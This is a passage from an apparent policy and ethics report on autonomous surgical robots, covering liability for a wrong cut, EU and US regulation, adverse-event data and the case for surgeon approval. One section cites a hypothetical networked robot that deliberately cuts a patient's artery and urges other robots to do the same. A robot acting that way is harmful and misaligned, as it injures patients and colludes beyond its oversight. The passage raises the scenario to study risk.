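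Even then, the objection has some force, because the lack of specialists is partly a policy choice. Faster transfers or more trained doctors might help the same patients sooner and with less risk. A review board has to judge the experiment against the care that currently exists, but a community being consulted may reasonably ask why it is being offered an experiment instead of the ambulances it has requested.

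## Who answers for an error and what regulators require

A patient who agrees to robotic surgery accepts its known risks, but can still seek compensation if someone was careless or the robot was defective. Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder while a surgeon watches with a finger on the stop button. The robot mistakes an artery that feeds the liver for the gallbladder's artery and moves its scissors towards it, and the scissors close after 0.6 seconds. The surgeon presses the button after 1.1 seconds, which is quick for a person but too late, and the patient loses part of the liver.

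The patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the policy. The table shows what the patient would usually have to prove in the United States, though details vary by state.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The surgeon was less careful than a competent surgeon would have been, and this caused the injury | Video, operation notes, the time of the button press, expert witnesses |
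| Hospital | A careless employee caused the injury, or the hospital's own training, staffing or maintenance did | Contracts, training and maintenance records, earlier incident reports |
| Manufacturer | A fault in production, an unsafe design or a poor warning caused the injury | Robot logs, design and test files, instructions, complaints from other hospitals |
| Developer of the policy | The policy was defective or the developer was careless, and this caused the injury | Training data, test results, the history of software versions |

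### The surgeon and the hospital

A bad result does not prove that the surgeon was careless. Expert witnesses have to say what a competent surgeon would have done, but they have little established practice to compare with because hospitals do not yet use robots that choose what to cut. The late button press is a weak basis for a claim, since hardly anyone could have stopped the scissors in 0.6 seconds.

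The surgeon's earlier decisions matter more. The surgeon may have approved the wrong artery on the screen, or used the robot on an inflamed gallbladder when its makers had tested it only on healthy ones. In two of the rabbit appendectomies, the surgeon handed over control even though some starting measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations. If a human patient were harmed after such a handover, a lawyer would ask about that decision first.

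Many American surgeons are not employees of the hospitals where they operate, so a hospital may not have to pay for a surgeon's mistake. It still has to pay for its own mistakes, such as letting an untrained person supervise or assigning one supervisor to several operations at once.

Wounded soldiers would have fewer legal options. American courts generally bar them from suing the government over injuries arising from their service, and a contractor that followed government specifications can often defeat a claim that the design was defective.

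### The manufacturer and the developer

In many states, a patient who claims that a design was unsafe must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. An obvious alternative here is a pause for approval before each cut, which would have taken only a few seconds and might have saved the artery.

The manufacturer may reply that its manual told the surgeon to supervise at all times. Manufacturers of medical devices generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient, and in 2017 the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital that bought its da Vinci robot. But telling the surgeon to supervise does not make the design safer if a person cannot react quickly enough to stop the instrument.

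The claim against the developer is probably the hardest to prove. American courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a product. If a court rules that it does not, the patient has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult because a neural network has no single line of code that an expert can point to as the mistake.

The training data may be better evidence. ImitateCholec, the dataset behind SRT-H, left out about 10% of organs because their anatomy was abnormal. If a company sold a policy trained on such data, the patient's lawyer could ask whether the company had told the robot's manufacturer about the gap and whether anyone had tested the policy on unusual arteries.

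### What the robot's log can show

The robot's log could show who should pay damages. If the policy selected the wrong artery, the software is at fault. If the policy selected the right artery but the arm moved elsewhere, the cause may be a mechanical fault or poor maintenance. If the surgeon overrode the robot just before the cut, the surgeon may bear more of the responsibility.

To separate these cases, the log has to record the camera images, the policy's outputs, the commanded and measured positions of each instrument, any alarms and everything the supervisor did, with all timestamps from the same clock. When a robot stalled during the pig gallbladder operation, the team compared the commands with the measured positions and traced the fault to the patient's side of the system.

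A log does not record what the surgeon noticed or understood, or show why the network selected the wrong artery. Experts could investigate the error by running the network on the recorded images, changing parts of them and seeing whether it recurs, but only if someone has kept the exact version of the network. The manufacturer usually controls both the log and the software needed to read it, so a patient who sues the manufacturer depends on it for the most important evidence.

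### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that a learned policy can do harm for which nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. They hold that it is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. If a robot cuts an artery because of patterns its policy learned, the developers did not choose that movement and could not have predicted it. The surgeon did not choose it either and had no time to stop it. A surgeon who made the same cut by hand could be blamed, so giving the task to the policy seems to remove the person who would have been responsible.

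People can be responsible for the decisions that led to a robot's wrong cut even if nobody could have predicted that particular cut. Everyone involved knew that the robot's control policy would sometimes cut the wrong tissue. People also decided how much testing was enough, how fast the scissors could move near an artery and whether the robot had to wait for approval. Similarly, a hospital can be responsible for rostering an exhausted surgeon without knowing which mistake the surgeon will make.

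The argument is stronger if all those decisions were reasonable, because then perhaps nobody deserves blame. But that is also true when a careful surgeon has bad luck. Because the robot's control policy cannot explain what went wrong or resolve to do better, as a surgeon can, someone at the manufacturer or hospital would need the duty to investigate and answer the patient's questions.

### Blaming the supervisor

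The opposite worry is that the supervisor takes the blame for an error that no supervisor could have prevented. Some researchers call such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A manufacturer could benefit from adding a supervisor who can do nothing useful, because that person could be blamed instead of the manufacturer.

Hindsight makes a jury more likely to blame the supervising surgeon, because the danger looks obvious when the video is paused at the moment the scissors turn towards the artery. A fairer test would be to show other surgeons the recording at normal speed, mixed with recordings of uneventful operations, and give each surgeon a stop button. If nobody stopped the robot in time, the fault would lie with the design and not the supervisor.

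Nagy and Haidegger expect liability to shift gradually from the surgeon to the manufacturer as robots become more autonomous. This is plausible, but no law specifies how to divide liability at each level of autonomy. At the middle levels, where the surgeon and the robot share the work, the surgeon and the manufacturer can each blame the other, and the patient has to wait while they argue over liability.

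### Paying without finding fault

A legislature can decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. A no-fault fund, like New Zealand's for injuries from medical treatment, pays patients without proof of carelessness. The fund is quicker for the patient, but it gives manufacturers less reason to improve the robot unless their contributions rise with the number of injuries.

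Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to pay claims, but insurers would need to know how often the robot fails. After eight successes in a row, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%. If each failure cost $1 million, the expected cost per operation could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $310,000. After 299 successes in a row, the upper figure falls to $10,000. An insurer might therefore refuse to cover a robot with a short record, or demand more testing first.

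According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree on AI systems in general, in force since September 30, 2026, lets injured people claim directly against the liability insurer and creates a presumption of causation, which the defendant can rebut. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight measures from a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life.

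### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen strict liability for software. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The official text, corrected in May 2026, includes products first sold on December 9, although many summaries say "after December 9". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new Directive (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

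The Directive would change the artery case in several ways:

- The manufacturer is liable for the whole robot, including a policy it bought from someone else. The developer is also liable if the policy was a defective component, and the patient can claim the full amount from either.
- The surgeon's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can't use the supervisor as a shield, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the surgeon afterwards.
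- The manufacturer cannot escape by showing that the robot was safe when sold if a later update under its control caused the defect.
- A hospital that substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's agreement, for example by retraining the policy, can count as its manufacturer once it puts the robot back into service.

The patient still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The patient would argue that nobody expects a robot to cut a healthy artery, while the manufacturer would argue that all gallbladder surgery carries this risk and that its robot made the injury rarer. The Directive does not settle this dispute, so a robot that is safer than surgeons on average could still lead to years of litigation.

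If a patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the log. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the case is too complex for the patient to prove and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

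A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, including software providers. But these companies can refuse to reveal trade secrets without creating a presumption that the product was defective. A patient may therefore do better to sue both the developer and the manufacturer.

Manufacturers do not have to pay if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence matters greatly for learned policies, because a manufacturer might argue that nobody can discover every error in a neural network. The patient could reply that tests on inflamed or unusual gallbladders would have exposed this one. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

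The Directive may not cover a robot in an academic trial, because it applies to products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. European medical device law fills part of this gap by requiring member states to have a system, such as insurance, that compensates people injured in device trials.

Each country's own law still governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed common rules for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. In October 2026, lawmakers were still divided over reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

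Britain has not yet brought software under strict product liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this change in October 2026 and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### How a robot reaches patients in the United States

Companies can bring a device to the American market in three main ways. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* put the cost of premarket approval at over $30 million in 2021, compared with less than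 $200,000 for a 510(k).

The da Vinci received 510(k) clearance in 2000 as equivalent to ordinary keyhole equipment. This comparison made sense because a surgeon controls both. To count as equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the old one, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety. The main question for a teleoperated robot is whether the instruments follow the surgeon's hands, but an autonomous robot also raises the question of whether the software chooses the right tissue.

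A robot cleared to operate under a surgeon's control is not cleared to act autonomously, even if the arms and scissors are identical. The manufacturer would need a new FDA decision before selling the autonomous version. The MASH teams have to start from a robot that a regulator has approved or is likely to approve. This should reduce doubts about the hardware, but it leaves the new software untested.

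*Hey Siri!* predicts that autonomous surgical robots will need premarket approval. That seems likely for a robot that chooses what to cut, but the FDA has not required it for all autonomous robots. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue by itself along a planned path, reached the market through De Novo classification instead.

The FDA review route also affects later lawsuits. In 2008 the United States Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or warnings, because states may not add to the requirements that the FDA has approved. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements. A 510(k) clearance usually doesn't block these state-law claims. If autonomous robots need premarket approval, liability may shift away from the surgeon without fully reaching the manufacturer.

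The sponsor of a high-risk device needs an investigational device exemption before testing it on people. The FDA and an institutional review board must both approve the trial, which must also meet the rules on consent. The exemption does not permit general sale of the device.

### Software that changes after approval

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Developers may want to retrain learned policies often, which could require repeated reviews. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the FDA each time.

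A plan might allow retraining for a new camera if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. It could not allow a surgeon-controlled robot to become autonomous, because the device has to keep its intended use. The choice of tests is crucial. In the Seoul team's simulator, retraining more of the image network lowered the offline error but made dangerous movements far more common, so a plan that relied on offline error would have allowed the more dangerous versions.

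The FDA may also have too few experts for this work. The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The FDA's parent department replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

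### European device law and the AI Act

In Europe, an autonomous surgical robot would have to satisfy two sets of rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation (a "notified body") has to assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system in a device that needs this assessment generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Industry groups wanted device law alone to apply, but lawmakers kept both.

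The AI Act's main duties for such systems do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| December 9, 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive starts to apply |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
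| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI in medical devices, a year later than planned |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, and it could discourage them from making safety improvements that would count as significant changes.

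The duty that bears most directly on the artery case is human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to make high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
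- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

A stop button alone would probably not meet this standard for scissors that reach an artery in 0.6 seconds. The manufacturer could slow the scissors near tissue or make the robot wait for approval. The robot must also stop in a safe state, because opening its jaws when someone presses stop could release a bleeding vessel. Article 14 does not say whether a person must approve each cut, so the supervisor could be either in the loop or on the loop.

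*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This criticism applies well to surgery, where a manufacturer can warn a surgeon about the bias, but the hospital decides how many operations that surgeon supervises and for how long.

The Commission's power to limit duties covers Article 14, and a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The August 2028 date is therefore more certain than the duties that will apply then.

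### Technical guidance on autonomy

Laws set safety requirements in general terms, but engineers need more detail. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards organisation, provides some in its technical report 60601-4-1. The report defines a degree of autonomy for medical equipment and guides manufacturers through risk management and usability engineering, the process of designing controls that people can use safely (IEC, 2017).

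The document bases the degree of autonomy on the same four jobs that Lee and colleagues use for their levels: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. For each job, a manufacturer can ask what happens if the robot or the person gets it wrong. In the artery case, the robot selected the target and made the cut, while the surgeon only monitored. With this analysis, the manufacturer would have seen before any operation that safety depended on the surgeon reacting within 0.6 seconds.

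The guidance also covers basic safety, such as protection from electric shock, and essential performance, meaning the functions whose failure would create an unacceptable risk. For this robot, telling one artery from another should count as essential performance. BSI's *PD IEC/TR 60601-4-1* describes the guidance as informative, so it advises manufacturers without setting a threshold they must meet. Nagy and Haidegger point to a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, for surgical robots' safety requirements.

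### What adverse-event reports can show

Surgeons already use AI in operating rooms, and some patients have blamed it for injured arteries. A Reuters investigation examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi is not a robot, and the surgeon holds the instruments. In the three years or so before the company behind TruDi added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

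At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025 in cases involving TruDi, a system that uses AI, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave wrong information about the position of an instrument. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued Acclarent. One alleges that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

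Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody can calculate the rate per operation without knowing how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate would hardly have changed. Publicity can also lead to more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Some incidents never reach the FDA, so a device with no reports is not necessarily safe.

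The reports also cannot show what caused an injury. Surgeons injured arteries in sinus operations before AI was used in them, and a report may establish only that TruDi was in use at the time. To find the cause, investigators would need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its true position. Court orders keep some of the evidence in the two lawsuits confidential, so the public may learn little even if the patients win.

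Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about AI devices of all kinds from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a recall means a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Researchers linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

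Limited testing may be one reason for early recalls. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices usually satisfy the FDA by pointing to older devices without AI, and that most do not have to test their devices on patients. Developers can still use the reports to decide what to test. A robot that relies on a navigation system like TruDi would need to detect a wrong position by itself, because no surgeon would be holding the instrument who might hesitate before cutting.

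## The arguments for and against requiring a human in the loop

European law requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk surgical robot, but it does not specify whether someone must approve each cut. Surgeons, ethicists and funding agencies disagree about whether such approval should be required, and some would let a robot operate with no surgeon involved.

### Three positions

The strictest position is that a doctor must approve every critical decision. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls this "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review an AI system's output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. Prokar Dasgupta, a professor of robotic surgery at King's College London who co-wrote *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and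 robotics* (2026), holds a similar view. He said in a statement carried by epocrates, a medical reference service, that human surgeons must "continue to be the chief decision-makers" because safe surgery needs a clear chain of authority.

Taken literally, the World Medical Association's rule would make autonomous surgery impossible, because a robot's control policy produces new movements every few seconds and no doctor could review them all. But the association also accepts that AI may act independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" if humans remain accountable. It does not say whether clipping an artery is such a task.

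A less strict position lets the robot act by itself while a surgeon watches and can intervene. Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, start from the precautionary principle, "better safe than sorry", and conclude that a surgeon in the loop is ethically necessary for now. But they require only that the surgeon can correct, override or stop the robot at any time. Since the robot need not wait for approval, their surgeon is on the loop by the usual definition. (Bramstedt works for the drug company Roche and owns its stock, and Jones is a paid member of its ethics advisory group.)

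The third position is that a robot may act without a surgeon when none can arrive in time. Adam Willis, who manages the MASH programme, defends this position in DARPA's *Sensor-guided robots could boost lifesaving combat casualty care* (2025). He says many soldiers die of injuries they could survive if they reached a surgeon quickly. The programme aims for robots that need "only limited direct human assistance" and are about as simple to use as an external defibrillator.

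Automated defibrillators are a precedent for robots that operate without human control, because they already determine whether to shock a patient when no doctor is present. But a defibrillator makes one decision from one electrical signal, and a patient whose heart has stopped will almost certainly die without help. A surgical robot can go wrong in many more ways, and it may operate on a patient who turns out not to be bleeding.

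Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, consider a similar exception for a different reason. They suggest a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which the robot plans and performs a limited task and nobody can block it. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak, bulging stretch of artery. A robot might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could, so the exception could apply even with a surgeon in the room. They call the question speculative, and no robot had reached this level when they wrote.

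### Carrying out an order and making the decision

A surgeon who marks an artery and tells the robot to clip it has already decided that the patient needs surgery and that this artery should be closed. The robot only has to place the clip accurately, which researchers can test by counting how many clips it places correctly. A robot that decides to open an artery also has to be right about the diagnosis, the alternatives and what the patient would accept, and even a perfect record of placing clips is no evidence that it can judge these.

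A surgeon's order can leave the robot more to decide than it seems. If the surgeon tells it to clip the gallbladder's artery, the robot still has to identify that artery. If it clips the liver's artery instead, the robot's decision caused the harm, even though it was carrying out an order. The surgeon can keep control of that decision by marking the target on the screen.

The table applies the three positions to an operation in which the robot clips an artery.

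| Choice | A surgeon must approve | A surgeon supervises | No surgeon can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to move the clip applier | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Which artery to clip | Robot proposes, surgeon approves | Robot, unless the surgeon stops it | Robot |
| Whether to operate at all | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, following rules that people set beforehand |

*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) disputes the idea that more autonomy means less human oversight, since people still keep the patient stable before surgery, position the patient, configure the robot and select its task and trajectory. This fairly describes robots that carry out a surgeon's plan, but not MASH, where a medic positions the robot and the system decides whether to treat.

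Human control also requires different work from the surgeon for each kind of choice. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, a surgeon who has delegated a task must watch the robot and override it if necessary, which is harder in soft tissue than in bone. A surgeon who approves a strategy must understand the reasons for it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. They suggest that robots may need to explain their plans so that surgeons can do this.

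### What a surgeon's judgement adds

One reason to keep a surgeon involved is that surgeons can come across problems they did not expect during an operation. In a fictional case by Jones and Bramstedt, a robot operates with no surgeon watching. It completes the operation but misses a treatable tumour next to its target. Six months later, the patient returns with pain, bleeding and a much larger tumour.

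The case assumes that a surgeon would have seen the tumour, although supervisors sometimes miss what is in plain view. Still, a surgeon knows what a tumour is without having been told to look for one, while a policy trained only to clip and cut has no way to report it. Jones and Bramstedt propose that robots should alert the surgeon when they are uncertain. That would help if the software detected a lump and classified it as unusual, but not if it never detected the lump. It would also help much less if the person beside the robot were a medic rather than a surgeon.

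Surgeons also decide whether to operate, and sometimes the right decision is not to. Robots trained by imitation are particularly weak at this decision. Every demonstration used for SRT-H and the rabbit appendectomies began after someone had decided to operate, so the recordings contain no examples of a good decision not to, and more recordings of the same kind would not fix this.

Developers could train a separate system on the records of patients who did and did not have surgery. *Balancing Ethics and Innovation* (De Simone, Deeken and Catena, 2025) reports that an AI tool called POTTER has predicted deaths and complications after emergency surgery more accurately than surgeons. This weakens the claim that only a surgeon can judge the risk. But POTTER predicts what will happen if the surgeon operates, and someone must still decide whether the risk is worth taking.

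Whether to operate depends partly on the patient's values. Suppose an operation gives an elderly woman a 40% chance of survival, probably in permanent care. Some patients in her position would want it and others would refuse, and nobody could work out her choice from a forecast of the outcome, however accurate.

A surgeon, like a robot, may not know what an unconscious patient would want if her family can't be reached. A medic who finds a card in her wallet stating her wishes would be better informed than a specialist who has never met her. Soldiers could also state their wishes before deployment, and the robot could follow them. Respect for the patient's values is therefore a good reason to involve a person in the decision, but that person does not have to be a surgeon.

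### Answerability and trust

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the principle, from the debate on autonomous weapons, that humans, not computers, should remain in control of the relevant decisions and so be morally responsible for them. In surgery, if a person must approve the robot's steps, the patient has a particular person to question afterwards.

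Requiring a person's approval during the operation makes that person answerable only if they had time to exercise real control. Otherwise, the better person to question may be someone who made an earlier decision, such as the health official who chose how much evidence of bleeding the robot needs before it operates. That official may have had months to decide, far longer than a surgeon approving a plan in an emergency. Answerability requires an identifiable person with a duty to answer, and approval during the operation is only one way to provide that person.

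Patients' trust is a more practical reason for requiring a human in the loop. The patients Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted a surgeon to oversee the robot and adapt to changes during the operation. *At the cutting edge*, a 2025 article on autonomous surgery, notes that patients have been reluctant to trust AI with diagnosis and that this scepticism may extend to robotic surgery.

The people interviewed had a surgeon available, whereas someone with no surgeon within reach has to choose between the robot and waiting. Patients' trust can also be misplaced if they accept a robot because a surgeon is watching, but the surgeon cannot react in time to prevent the likely errors.

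### One fault in many patients

A fault in a surgical robot's software can harm patients wherever hospitals use it, while a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. Jones and Bramstedt imagine a networked robot that deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same, which could affect more than 50,000 patients. A faulty update could have much the same effect without any malice.

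Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a robot once a day, and an update introduces a fault that injures one patient in 200. The fault would injure about five patients a day, or 150 in a month. If supervisors stopped the robot in time in half of these cases, 75 patients would still be injured. If the manufacturer had first sent the update to only 20 hospitals, about three patients would have been injured in the month, even without supervisors.

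Releasing updates gradually protects better against faults shared by many robots than having a surgeon at every table, though the two work well together. Three injuries in a month could be mistaken for bad luck, but a surgeon who saw exactly what the robot did could report the cause after the first one. If no surgeon is watching, the manufacturer would have to review the recordings quickly.

### The case against requiring approval

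The main objection to a strict requirement is that it denies treatment to people who have no surgeon nearby. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) suggests that fully autonomous robots could go to remote areas to give patients better surgical care.

Ficuciello and colleagues reply that such robots may cost too much. They might treat wealthy patients, astronauts and wounded soldiers, and do little for fairness. A remote clinic also needs an anaesthetist, blood, sterile instruments and nurses for the days after surgery. A robot would add little at a clinic that lacks all of these, but it could help a great deal at one that lacks only a surgeon, perhaps because its single surgeon is on leave.

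Robots may also be more consistent than people. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, point out that robots do not get tired or have momentary lapses of attention. Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, compare partial autonomy in surgery to cruise control and lane-keeping in cars, which reduce tedium and make the result more regular. STAR's evenly spaced stitches are an example of this regularity.

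But this is only a reason to let the robot carry out the movements, not to let it choose them. A surgeon can order a movement as easily as make it, and a robot that consistently picks the wrong artery is worse than a surgeon who occasionally does.

Speed is, in principle, a stronger objection to requiring human approval. Ficuciello and colleagues doubt that a robot can always wait for approval and still do the best for the patient. If a robot could plan and act faster than people, they suggest, it might start its plan by default and leave the surgeon only a brief chance to veto it.

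So far the robots have been slower than surgeons. STAR took more than twice as long in live pigs, and approvals are not the reason these robots are slow. How much blood a patient loses while the robot waits for an approval depends on who gives it. A patient losing half a litre a minute would lose about 80 ml while a surgeon in the room took ten seconds to approve a clip, but a litre if the robot had to wait two minutes for a distant surgeon to answer a call.

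Critics of the requirement also say that supervision is often nominal. The campaign group Article 36, which Ficuciello and colleagues quote, gave the example of someone who presses a weapon's fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control, and a surgeon who approves every plan after a glance has little more.

Supervisors can also cause harm. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) recommends human supervision, but notes that this assumes monitoring and intervention do not cause errors. Suppose a robot would injure 2% of patients unsupervised, and a supervisor prevents half of these injuries. The supervisor also takes over needlessly in 5% of operations, and one in ten of these takeovers injures the patient. With these invented figures, supervision reduces the injury rate from 2% to 1.5%. If a safer robot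 would injure only 0.5% of patients unsupervised, the same supervisor would raise the rate to 0.75%.

The usual reply is to improve supervision by giving the surgeon more time, better information and practice at taking over. That is right wherever it is possible, but it becomes harder as robots take on work that few people can do. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether less experienced surgeons could properly supervise a robot that joins tiny blood vessels, when the robot's purpose is to let them offer an operation they could not perform themselves. Supervision would be even harder for a medic. Requiring approval from someone who cannot judge the plan delays the operation without making it safer.

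### What reviews and interviews have found

Published opinion mostly favours keeping the surgeon in charge, but very little of it is about robots in emergencies. De Simone and colleagues searched four databases for articles on the ethics of AI in surgical or emergency care from 2010 to 2024. They found 387, read 112 in full and kept 67. They grouped the concerns raised in these articles under accountability, transparency, data quality, autonomy, liability, and privacy and consent.

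They conclude that AI should support a surgeon's judgement, not replace it, and describe fully autonomous surgery as "not yet ethically or legally acceptable in humans". They also found that few of the articles explained in detail how to manage the risks.

The review is a useful summary of the concerns, but it is weak evidence about autonomous robots. De Simone and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the articles, and their listed search terms included neither "robot" nor "autonomous". Only three of the 11 key studies in their table are about emergency surgery, and these cover two prediction tools and a survey of surgeons. The review cites STAR as an example of full autonomy, although its operator adjusted a third of its stitches in live pigs. Most of the literature also comes from high-income countries, where a surgeon is more likely to be available.

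In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) asked ten experts about a tiny robot that would enter the womb to remove polyps or block the fallopian tubes. The experts saw promise in the idea but often said a physician should supervise the robot throughout. One gynaecologist said a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval.

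The result provides little evidence about emergencies. The robot exists only as drawings and a description, and blocking the fallopian tubes is elective and can wait for a surgeon. The description already required a physician to approve every irreversible action, so the experts were partly agreeing with what they had been shown. The researchers interviewed no patients, and they reconstructed the quotations from written notes. They report interviewing two anaesthesiologists, but their table of participants lists an extra nurse and an extra engineer instead.

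Some surgeons may also be judging robots by exaggerated accounts. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint published by the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs (2026) writes that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. If he means SRT-H, that system performed only one step of the operation, on organs already removed from animals.

*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, finds that most authors discuss only one of three concerns: avoiding harm, advancing the patient's interests, and keeping control and responsibility. It therefore remains unclear how to balance these concerns when they conflict, as they do when a surgeon can stay in control only if the patient waits.

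### A patient three hours from a surgeon

Suppose a patient is bleeding into the abdomen three hours from the nearest surgeon, and a robot is available immediately. The comparison below rests on four assumptions, and the figures are invented:

- The patient has a 10% risk of dying in each hour of waiting.
- The surgeon's operation has a 5% risk of death, however long the patient has waited.
- The robot's treatment has a risk r of a fatal complication, including failure to stop the bleeding.
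- Only survival counts.

A patient who waits t hours has to survive both the wait and the operation, so the chance of survival is 0.9ᵗ × 0.95. With the robot it is 1 − r. The two are equal when

r = 1 − 0.9ᵗ × 0.95

For a three-hour wait, the robot is the better choice if its risk, r, is below about 31%, even if that is several times the surgeon's risk.

The last column of the table gives the number of consecutive operations without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot's risk is below the break-even level.

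| Wait for a surgeon | Survival with the surgeon | Break-even r | Operations needed without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 59 |
| 1 hour | 86% | 14% | 20 |
| 1.5 hours | 81% | 19% | 15 |
| 3 hours | 69% | 31% | 9 |
| 6 hours | 50% | 50% | 5 |

Nagy and Haidegger write that a manufacturer must show that its robot performs at least as well as a human surgeon. That standard is right when a surgeon is available. But when the nearest surgeon is three hours away, it would rule out a robot with a 15% risk of death, even though the patient would face a 30% risk without it.

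The answer also depends on how accurate the diagnosis is. If the robot operates on every patient at the same risk, but only half are bleeding and the rest would be fine without surgery, waiting harms only half of them, and the break-even r falls from 31% to about 15%. Even a robot with perfect surgical technique could therefore do more harm than good if it selects patients poorly.

Nobody will know r exactly when the first patients arrive. Suppose the evidence suggests a four-in-five chance that r is 10% and a one-in-five chance that it is 60%. The average is 20%, so the robot is still the better choice for a single patient, who cares only about the overall chance of survival.

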